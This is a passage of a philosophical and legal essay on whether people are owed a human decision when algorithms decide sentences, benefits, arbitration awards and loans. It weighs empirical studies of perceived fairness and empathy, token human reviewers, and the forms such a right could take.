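The Nation (2026) claims that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The participants seem to have disagreed, since they saw little difference between the judge and the algorithm in John's chance to speak. But they were guessing how an imaginary man would feel, and someone whose own liberty is at stake might feel differently.

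The participants also did not distinguish much between kinds of decision. Tasioulas and Susienka think a human decider matters especially when a court sentences someone. In the first experiment, the gap was larger for the sentence (0.56 points) than for the camera (0.35), as they would expect, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Adding a person

Courts are more likely to let a judge consult an algorithm than to replace her with one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this kind of consultation in two experiments with 7,651 people. Participants again judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration, but in some cases a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This closed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human did very little reviewing.

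Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found something similar, and they did ask about interactional justice. People rated AI judges significantly lower than human judges on both interactional and procedural justice, but they viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions. This is the most direct evidence that people associate respectful treatment with a person's involvement. It also suggests that people may feel respected even when the person involved does little.

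Chen and colleagues warn that institutions could exploit this through "human-washing", by using a reviewer in name only to make a flawed algorithm acceptable. If a judge approved an algorithm's sentence after ten seconds, the defendant might feel better than if no judge had been involved, even though she had hardly considered his case. Courts that chose their procedures by how fair they seemed to people would have no reason to give the judge more time.

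### The words and who wrote them

Ratings of imaginary trials are weak evidence of how people feel when they tell someone about their own troubles and get an answer. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation they were dealing with, and sent each of them a reply from either a person or an AI. They also varied whether the reply was labeled as human or AI, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

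*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels in that experiment were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. The AI label reduced how heard people felt by about as much as the AI's wording increased it.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Every reply was AI-generated, but some participants were told that a human had written theirs. According to a summary by Hebrew University (2025), where Rubin was a doctoral student, people rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* adds that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when they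 could have had an AI's immediately.

A kind letter gives the reader evidence that somebody thought about her and cared what happened to her. If she learns that a program wrote it, she loses that evidence, so she can reasonably value the letter less without being prejudiced against machines, even though the words are identical. She would also value a birthday card less if she learned that her friend's secretary had chosen and signed it. The experiments measure how much the belief in a human author matters to people, but they don't show whether it should matter.

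People also differ in how they react to empathy from a program. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot*, a study of a chatbot meant to help people cope with stress, one participant was annoyed that it mimicked empathy, while another thought its message was kind despite knowing it was automated.

People choose replies from humans slightly more often than replies from AI, but they like the AI's replies better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine misfortunes, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. After each one, they chose between a human's reply and an AI's, both truthfully labelled. In the first study, 152 people chose the human 57 per cent of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. A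 second study, of 196 students, had almost the same result.

In those two studies, five undergraduate research assistants wrote all the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the others. A third study, with 195 students, used better human replies, some of them by people trained to respond to crises. The AI's advantage in making people feel heard fell to 0.21 points, and the students chose a human 62 per cent of the time. So the AI's advantage depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. An applicant in a real office may meet someone more like a busy research assistant than a trained counsellor.

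Wenger and colleagues also found that people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, and that they felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort. This affects the argument that an official shows respect by giving an applicant some of his limited time. A program can write a long, careful-sounding reply in seconds, so people can easily believe the reply took effort when it did not. If they judge by length or polish, they may also undervalue an official who thought hard about a case and wrote two lines.

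The responders in these experiments had no power over the people who wrote to them. A welfare claimant usually wants more than comfort from an official, because the official may be able to restore her payments. That people liked a sympathetic message doesn't show that she would be equally content with a machine that turned her down.

Labelling something as human or AI work may also have a different effect on advice than on decisions. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that 1,050 people rated medical advice as slightly more empathic and reliable when its label named a human author. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the AI's alone, whereas joint decisions in the court experiments did much better than a machine's. Perhaps this is because people thinking about a court care who makes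 the final decision, while readers of advice care who wrote it.

### Choosing the machine

Some people do prefer machines. In the first three of the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, between 11 and 25 per cent of participants chose the AI in most of their trials. But they were choosing a source of sympathy for an imaginary misfortune, so these figures cannot confirm Huq's explanation that people choose a machine because they fear an official's contempt.

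The American legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested another reason in 1977. As Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia recount, he thought ordinary people might see the law as more impartial if computers took over some of it, because they doubted that judges could escape their prejudices and privileged position. If so, the groups with the most reason to distrust judges might be the most comfortable with algorithms.

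The experiments of 2026 give little support to the idea that people who fear biased judges trust machines more. Chen and colleagues found that adding a human reviewer made an algorithm seem as fair as a human alone to white and conservative participants, but closed only part of the gap for Black liberals. Black liberals may have expected the algorithm to have learned the prejudices of earlier judges, and doubted that the reviewer would correct them.

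The Regulatory Review gives commercial examples, such as Carvana, which advertises an app that makes it easy for people to sell it their cars. But people who like the app may just want to avoid haggling, which has little to do with fear of an official's contempt.

None of this refutes Huq, because his claim is about hurried officials who may dislike the people in front of them, while the judge in John Smith's story was experienced and highly accurate. To test his claim fairly, researchers would have to let real applicants describe their debts or illnesses either to a machine or to the sort of official they would meet, and then ask how ashamed or exposed they felt.

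Huq's prediction that our children will find machine decisions ordinary is also hard to test with these studies. The people who read about John Smith in 2020 had never used ChatGPT, and may have imagined a hearing before an algorithm very differently from how people would today. But we can't measure any change by comparing them with participants in later experiments, who answered different questions about different cases. Researchers would need to ask similar groups the same questions every few years. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* suggests that attitudes towards machines that express empathy can improve with familiarity, which at least makes Huq's prediction plausible.

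### Feeling respected and being respected

Applicants can feel respected when no one has respected them, so even a perfect survey of their feelings would not settle whether anyone had. In Rubin and colleagues' study, participants who were told that a human had written the replies they received thought them more authentic, although no human had written them. A housing office could produce the same feeling by signing its program's letters with the name of an invented official. Applicants might then feel more respected, but only because the office had deceived them, which is disrespectful.

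People can also be respected without feeling it. Suppose an official spends an evening on an applicant's file, works out the best argument for her, checks it with a colleague and reluctantly turns her down in a short letter with standard wording. She thinks nobody read her application, but he gave her claims their full weight. She can fairly complain that he did not tell her what he had considered, but not that he ignored her. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* similarly argues that a mother's empathy for her child does not lose its value just because the child doesn't take it to be genuine.

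Whether an applicant is heard at a hearing depends on whether the decider takes what she says into account. Her feelings are some evidence of this, since people often notice when a listener is bored or has made up his mind. They are weaker evidence when the decider is a machine, which can write attentive replies whether or not her words affect the result.

Research on fair treatment can distract people from the difference between feeling respected and being respected. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that the social-scientific approach to fair procedure has obscured important moral questions, and that tactics which help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as measurement. If a police force trained its officers to seem interested so that people would go along with unjustified searches, those people might still rate their treatment as excellent.

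Still, feelings matter to the case for a human decision in two ways. Humiliation is painful, so an office that can easily avoid it should do so, whether or not its procedure is disrespectful in any deeper sense. And if respect depends partly on convention, as Sparrow argued about weapons, then whether a procedure insults people depends partly on what they take it to mean. A government that introduced machine sentencing knowing that its citizens regarded it as an insult would be showing them some contempt.

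The experiments suggest that people disapprove of decisions by algorithm but are not outraged by them. They rated the algorithm about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, and thought better of it when there was a hearing or a clear explanation. A minority may feel more strongly than the average suggests, and observers may be less angry than someone whose own case a machine has decided. Still, this evidence is too weak to show that the public already sees an ordinary machine decision as a grave insult. People's reactions are an even poorer guide to what a human reviewer should do, because they were as satisfied with a reviewer who barely looked at the case as with one who examined it properly.

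## What the human must do, and which right each reason supports

A reviewer who barely looks at a case may leave people satisfied, but she gives them little of what the arguments for a human decision promise. A benefits officer might review a computer program's refusals in batches of forty, with about four minutes for each. She can reverse any of them, but she rarely opens the attachment containing the claimant's own explanation. Every refusal goes out under her name, so in some sense a person decided each case, but whether the claimants gained anything from that depends on what she did beyond approving the refusals.

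### People who cannot change the result

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish a person who influences the outcome of particular cases from one who only seems to. They describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns an applicant away because her insurance card is on her phone and the rules require paper. He looks like someone who could make an exception, so she pleads with him, but he has no authority to make one. They call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after features that designers keep as ornament once their original purpose has gone, such as the shutter click of a phone's camera.

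The clerk is worse than useless if the applicant tries to persuade him instead of looking for someone with the power to help. People also make the opposite mistake. Users of a social network may think a machine removed their post when a human reviewer did, and so complain about automation.

EU officials tried to rule out token reviewers when they advised on Article 22. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues report, the officials wanted the reviewer to have the "authority and competence to change the decision", and said someone who routinely applies the machine's results does not qualify. The clerk fails this test because he has no authority. The benefits officer has authority and competence but hardly uses either. To use them she would need more time, the claimant's explanation, and a manager who did not mark her down for slowing the queue.

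People can also want a human presence without wanting a human decision. In 2019 a doctor upset an American patient's family by using a robot's screen to tell the patient that he was dying. The family wanted a person in the room, even though a person had made the prognosis. Coglianese's proposed right to human empathy would meet a wish like theirs.

### Blame without control

A reviewer with little control may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator. Slate (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom American regulations hold responsible for the whole flight even though software controls a modern aircraft for most of it.

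Suppose the benefits program starts refusing people because it misreads a new form. If newspapers report this, the agency can say that an officer approved every refusal. The claimants can then blame her, but she did not choose the program, could not see how it read the form, and had four minutes for each case. Blaming her also draws attention away from the managers who arranged her work. If people are owed a decider who can answer for the decision, that person must have enough control over it to deserve the blame.

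*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that rely on facial recognition. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it.

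Green uses "oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm gives its result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. His criticism applies directly to the benefits officer, but less clearly to an official who hears appeals. An appellant usually brings a reason to think the result is wrong, and perhaps a document to prove it, so the official does not have to find the mistake alone.

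Few recent published figures seem to exist on how often reviewers depart from a system's output, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. If the officer changes one refusal in a hundred, she may be paying no attention, or the program may be right 99 times in a hundred. The agency could learn more by slipping refusals it knows are wrong into her batches and counting how many she changes.

A study of child-welfare screening, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found better results where staff could consider other information and override a risk score. Staff could do this more easily if they had experience of deciding without the system. If that is right, review may get worse as experienced officers retire and the agency replaces them with people who have only checked a program's work.

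Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that an agency with enough staff to review every decision well enough to defend each one as their own would not need the program. This is a good objection to having a person approve everything, but an appeal avoids it because officials review only the cases in which somebody objects and can spend an hour on each.

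### An arbitrator who starts from a machine's draft

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes in late 2025. By mid-2026, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, it worked as follows:

1. Both parties agree to use it. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
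2. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The program summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The program analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit its work and comment on it.
4. The program drafts a decision, called an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The second step improves on many hearings because it lets the parties correct a misunderstanding before it does any harm. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that parties often feel the judge or arbitrator did not adequately understand their evidence or arguments. However, the parties are checking only what the program recorded, and they still depend on the arbitrator to take in what they said.

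The American Arbitration Association insists that the decision is the arbitrator's own, and its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for catching the program's errors. The arbitrator has much more control than the benefits officer, because they can change the analysis before the program drafts anything. But by then the program has already set out the issues, and the arbitrator may find it hard to think of one it left out.

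The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or only signed it. The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent sooner, but gives no figure for how often arbitrators change a draft. It could publish that figure without revealing any particular draft. It could also have arbitrators write down a provisional conclusion before they read the program's.

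This arrangement suits two firms that are arguing over an unpaid invoice and can each refuse it. It would be much less acceptable for a claimant who had no choice and nobody to represent her. Faegre Drinker reported that the association planned to extend the arrangement in 2026 to other subjects and larger sums, although the mid-2026 page still described construction disputes between two parties, decided on documents alone. As such arrangements spread, a law that requires only "a human decision" will become harder to apply. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid deciders will blur the line between human and machine decisions.

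### Matching the reasons to the forms

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), Josiah Ober, a classicist and political scientist at Stanford, and Tasioulas propose a right that could take the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal, depending on the decision. They have in mind decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as hiring, sentencing, loans, welfare, university admissions and priority for medical treatment.

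"Why a Person Should Decide" does not say which form of the right belongs to which decision. It leaves that to democratic debate with advice from experts, and expects countries to differ. This is reasonable for the details, but it leaves a great deal open. One country could forbid machines to sentence anyone, another could let them sentence everyone and offer an appeal, and both could claim to respect the right.

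The reasons behind the right narrow the choice. This table gives the form that each one best supports:

| Reason | What the human must do | Form | Can the person waive it? | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not being treated as an object | Make the person's claims count where no other safeguard does | Appeal, as one safeguard among several | The review, yes; the institution's duty, no | Any serious decision |
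| Not being judged as a statistic | Nothing that only a human can do | None; a right to better evidence | Rarely relevant | Penalties and findings of fault |
| Recognition | Judge the case and take responsibility for it | Opt-out | Yes | Grave decisions, above all sentences |
| Role-reversibility | Be open to judgment under the same rules | Ban | No | Trials |
| Being heard by a person | Listen directly, with power to change the result | Appeal before the decision takes effect | Yes | Disputes about conduct or circumstances |
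| Answerability | Reach a judgment and defend it | Human decision from the start, or a fresh one on appeal | Only in part | Decisions that condemn someone |
| The best decision | Prevent more harm than they cause | Appeal, where it improves results | Yes | Decisions with answers that someone can check |

Recognition supports an opt-out better than an appeal because the person wants somebody to judge her, and an appeal provides this only after a machine has decided her case. A hearing can come later, as long as the official is free to change his mind and nothing irreversible has happened. An appeal can also provide someone to answer for the decision, but only if the official decides the whole case afresh. If he just checks whether the machine's result was reasonable, he can answer only for leaving it in place.

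Ober and Tasioulas add an argument about solidarity that would apply even to a conscious machine. The reasons that apply to human beings depend partly on our needs and weaknesses, which a machine would not share. They think the same merciful sentence would mean something different coming from a machine, because the machine could not see itself in the offender's place. This may well matter to someone asking a court for mercy, but it matters much less to a claimant who wants the office to notice that it has added up her income wrongly.

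### Giving up the right

If the reason for a human decision is that it benefits the claimant, she should normally be able to decline it and have the machine decide instead. Susienka accepts this where the benefit is recognition, and people already decline hearings by not turning up.

Shany's view is compatible with this. He argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right, and one mark of human rights is that they are inalienable. By "inalienable" he means that a person has the right whatever her status or conduct, so nobody can take it from her. A claimant who once lied on a form, for example, would keep it. This doesn't mean she must use it every time, just as citizens can skip an election without losing the right to vote.

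Role-reversibility is different because it protects equality among all citizens, and one defendant cannot give that up for everyone. American federal courts treat juries somewhat similarly, since a defendant can give up a jury trial only if the prosecution and the court agree. Answerability falls in between because a defendant can decline an explanation, but other citizens may still want somebody to answer for imprisoning him.

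A waiver also counts for little if the alternative is bad enough. If a claimant with no money for food can have a machine's decision today or a person's in four months, choosing the machine does not show that she prefers it. For her waiver to count, the office would have to offer a human decision within a tolerable time, tell her what she is giving up, and let her change her mind if the machine's decision goes against her.

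The American Arbitration Association's requirement that both parties agree suggests a fourth form, an opt-in, under which a human decides unless the person affected chooses the machine. Unlike under an opt-out, someone who does not understand the choice, or never hears of it, gets a human decision without having to act.

### A prison sentence, a benefit and a loan

The reasons for a human decision are strongest when a court sends someone to prison, and an appeal alone would not satisfy them well. The defendant might have to wait in prison for a person to consider his case, and the judge would start from the number the machine gave. Recognition, hearing and answerability together support a right to be sentenced by a person from the start, with a machine used only if the defendant asks for one. A legislature would have to rely on role-reversibility or some other public reason to forbid him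 from choosing a machine.

The case for a human decision on a benefits claim depends on why the office refused it. If the computer program found that the claimant earned too much, she needs a way to correct the figures, and an official is necessary only if the program cannot handle her explanation. If it found that she left her job without good reason, somebody has to judge her conduct, and she may have an explanation that the form has no place for, so she has a good claim to explain herself to an official who can restore the money. If it found that she committed fraud, the refusal begins to resemble a criminal sentence, and the case for a human decision from the start is much stronger.

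A loan refusal is at the other extreme, because the bank isn't condemning anyone. Ober and Tasioulas include loans in their list, but develop their arguments about explanation, accountability and solidarity for courts. The applicant's best claims are to accurate data and a way to correct it. She can often go to another lender, which gives her a kind of opt-out. But if all the lenders rely on the same faulty credit file, she has a much better claim to have someone investigate it.

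### Do the reasons prove too much?

A critic can say that these arguments condemn much of public administration and so don't show that anything is wrong with machines in particular. Officers worked through forty files in a morning long before agencies had computer programs. If the benefits officer fails to recognize, hear and answer to her claimants, so did those officers, and so do many courts that deal with minor offences in a few minutes each.

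Defenders can accept the first part of this, since it isn't absurd to think that many officials treat people badly. But the law would then have to give the people who decide enough time, the person's own account and the power to act on it. For example, if a government banned machine sentencing but gave judges only six minutes a case, the ban would do very little for defendants.

The objection also matters when an office can afford only a hurried official or a careful program. The official's main advantage is that a claimant can reasonably reproach him. That has some value, but probably not enough to justify a much greater risk that she will lose her home by mistake.

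Shany has also considered whether these reasons extend beyond decisions. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* suggests that some of the reasons for a right against automated decisions could also support a broader right to deal with people. If it matters that a fellow human being understands us, it may also matter in a classroom or a care home, even when nobody is making a decision.

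A defender can reply that when an institution decides about someone, it exercises power over her and so owes her a justification. A pupil who would simply prefer a human teacher cannot demand one. This reply works for the arguments from hearings and answerability, but it does not limit the argument from solidarity in the same way, since a lonely patient may need human company more than a claimant needs a person to sign the decision.

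Not every momentous decision calls for a human judge either, as the ranking of kidney patients suggested. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think full automation may be best for some very high-stakes choices, such as lotteries, where we do not want anyone judging who deserves to win.

### An individual right or a duty on institutions

The philosopher Linda Eggert raised a related doubt in a February 2024 lecture at Magdalen College, Oxford. *On the "Right to a Human Decision"* (Eggert, 2024) considered three grounds for the right: dignity, the wish for a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. She concluded that such a right is surprisingly hard, though not impossible, to justify, and that it might give us "considerably more than we bargained for". She suggested that broader principles of justice, which do not reduce to individual rights, may often achieve the right's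 aims better. She does not seem to have published a paper based on the lecture, but the right remains part of her research at Stanford, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Linda Eggert*.

On a common view, someone has a right when an interest of hers is important enough to give others a duty to her, and the duty doesn't burden them unreasonably. The interest in being heard fits this view well. If an office hears every claimant except her, she has a complaint of her own, even if the office has a good record. The worry that judges will lose their skills, or that companies will gain too much power, doesn't give any particular claimant such a complaint.

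Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, also defends an individual right, but does so by looking at how states have justified new human rights in the past. They have usually offered moral claims, a cost-benefit analysis of the problem, and evidence of wide political support. He finds most of this pattern in the laws and declarations on automated decisions, although their drafters have not yet claimed broad support across nations, as drafters did for other rights.

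This is good evidence of how the law may develop but weaker evidence that the right is justified, because he mostly examines the justifications lawmakers have given and does not offer a new theory of which ones are sound. A legislature can appeal to dignity without showing that a machine decision violates it.

Shany also thinks the right would have to be new because it is hard to derive from existing ones such as privacy or due process. Yet many of the concerns he collects are about participation, discrimination and arbitrary power, which existing rights already address. If the best argument is about being heard, courts could perhaps extend the existing right to a fair hearing. A new human right would add most in dealings with companies because, as Shany points out, states would have a duty to protect people from them as well.

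Green would put the main duty on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. If the algorithm was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

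This would have helped people like Catherine Taylor, because people can't appeal against a mistake they don't know about. But the public might approve a harsh program for people it dislikes, such as prisoners or migrants, and an individual right would give those people a way to challenge the program. The right also depends on duties, because an applicant can hardly use it unless the office tells her that the decision to refuse her was made by a machine and what that decision was based on.

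### Other people in the queue

When an official spends an hour on one person, others have to wait. Ober and Tasioulas acknowledge that such delays are a serious argument for AI judges, citing backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. People waiting for those courts have rights too, and some may die before anyone hears their case.

How long people wait depends greatly on the form of the right. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week and its officials have 180 hours a week to spend on them. If the law bans machine decisions and each application takes half an hour, the officials can decide 360 a week. The other 640 join the queue, so after a year 33,280 people are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait about 92 weeks.

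Now suppose a machine decides first and 200 people a week appeal. Each hearing takes an hour, and the officials can hold 180 a week. After a year, 1,040 people are in the queue and the wait is just under six weeks. Everyone the machine accepted has had their money from the start.

The office could eliminate even that queue by cutting each appeal from 60 minutes to 54. This would probably do little harm, but under the same pressure the office could later cut appeals to 40 minutes and then to 10, until the officials were no more use than the benefits officer with her batches of forty. The office could instead pay people while they wait, as New York had to do after *Goldberg* for those already receiving welfare. The public would then bear more of the cost of delay, and some of the money would go to people who turned out to be ineligible.

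Another advantage of letting people choose, rather than banning machine decisions, is that each person who accepts the machine shortens the queue for those who want a human. In a country with millions of cases waiting, even defendants who insist on a human judge might get one sooner. But a government could also take the savings and let the human queue grow until hardly anyone could wait that long. A law that gave people the choice would therefore need to limit how long they wait for a person and specify what happens if the office misses that limit.
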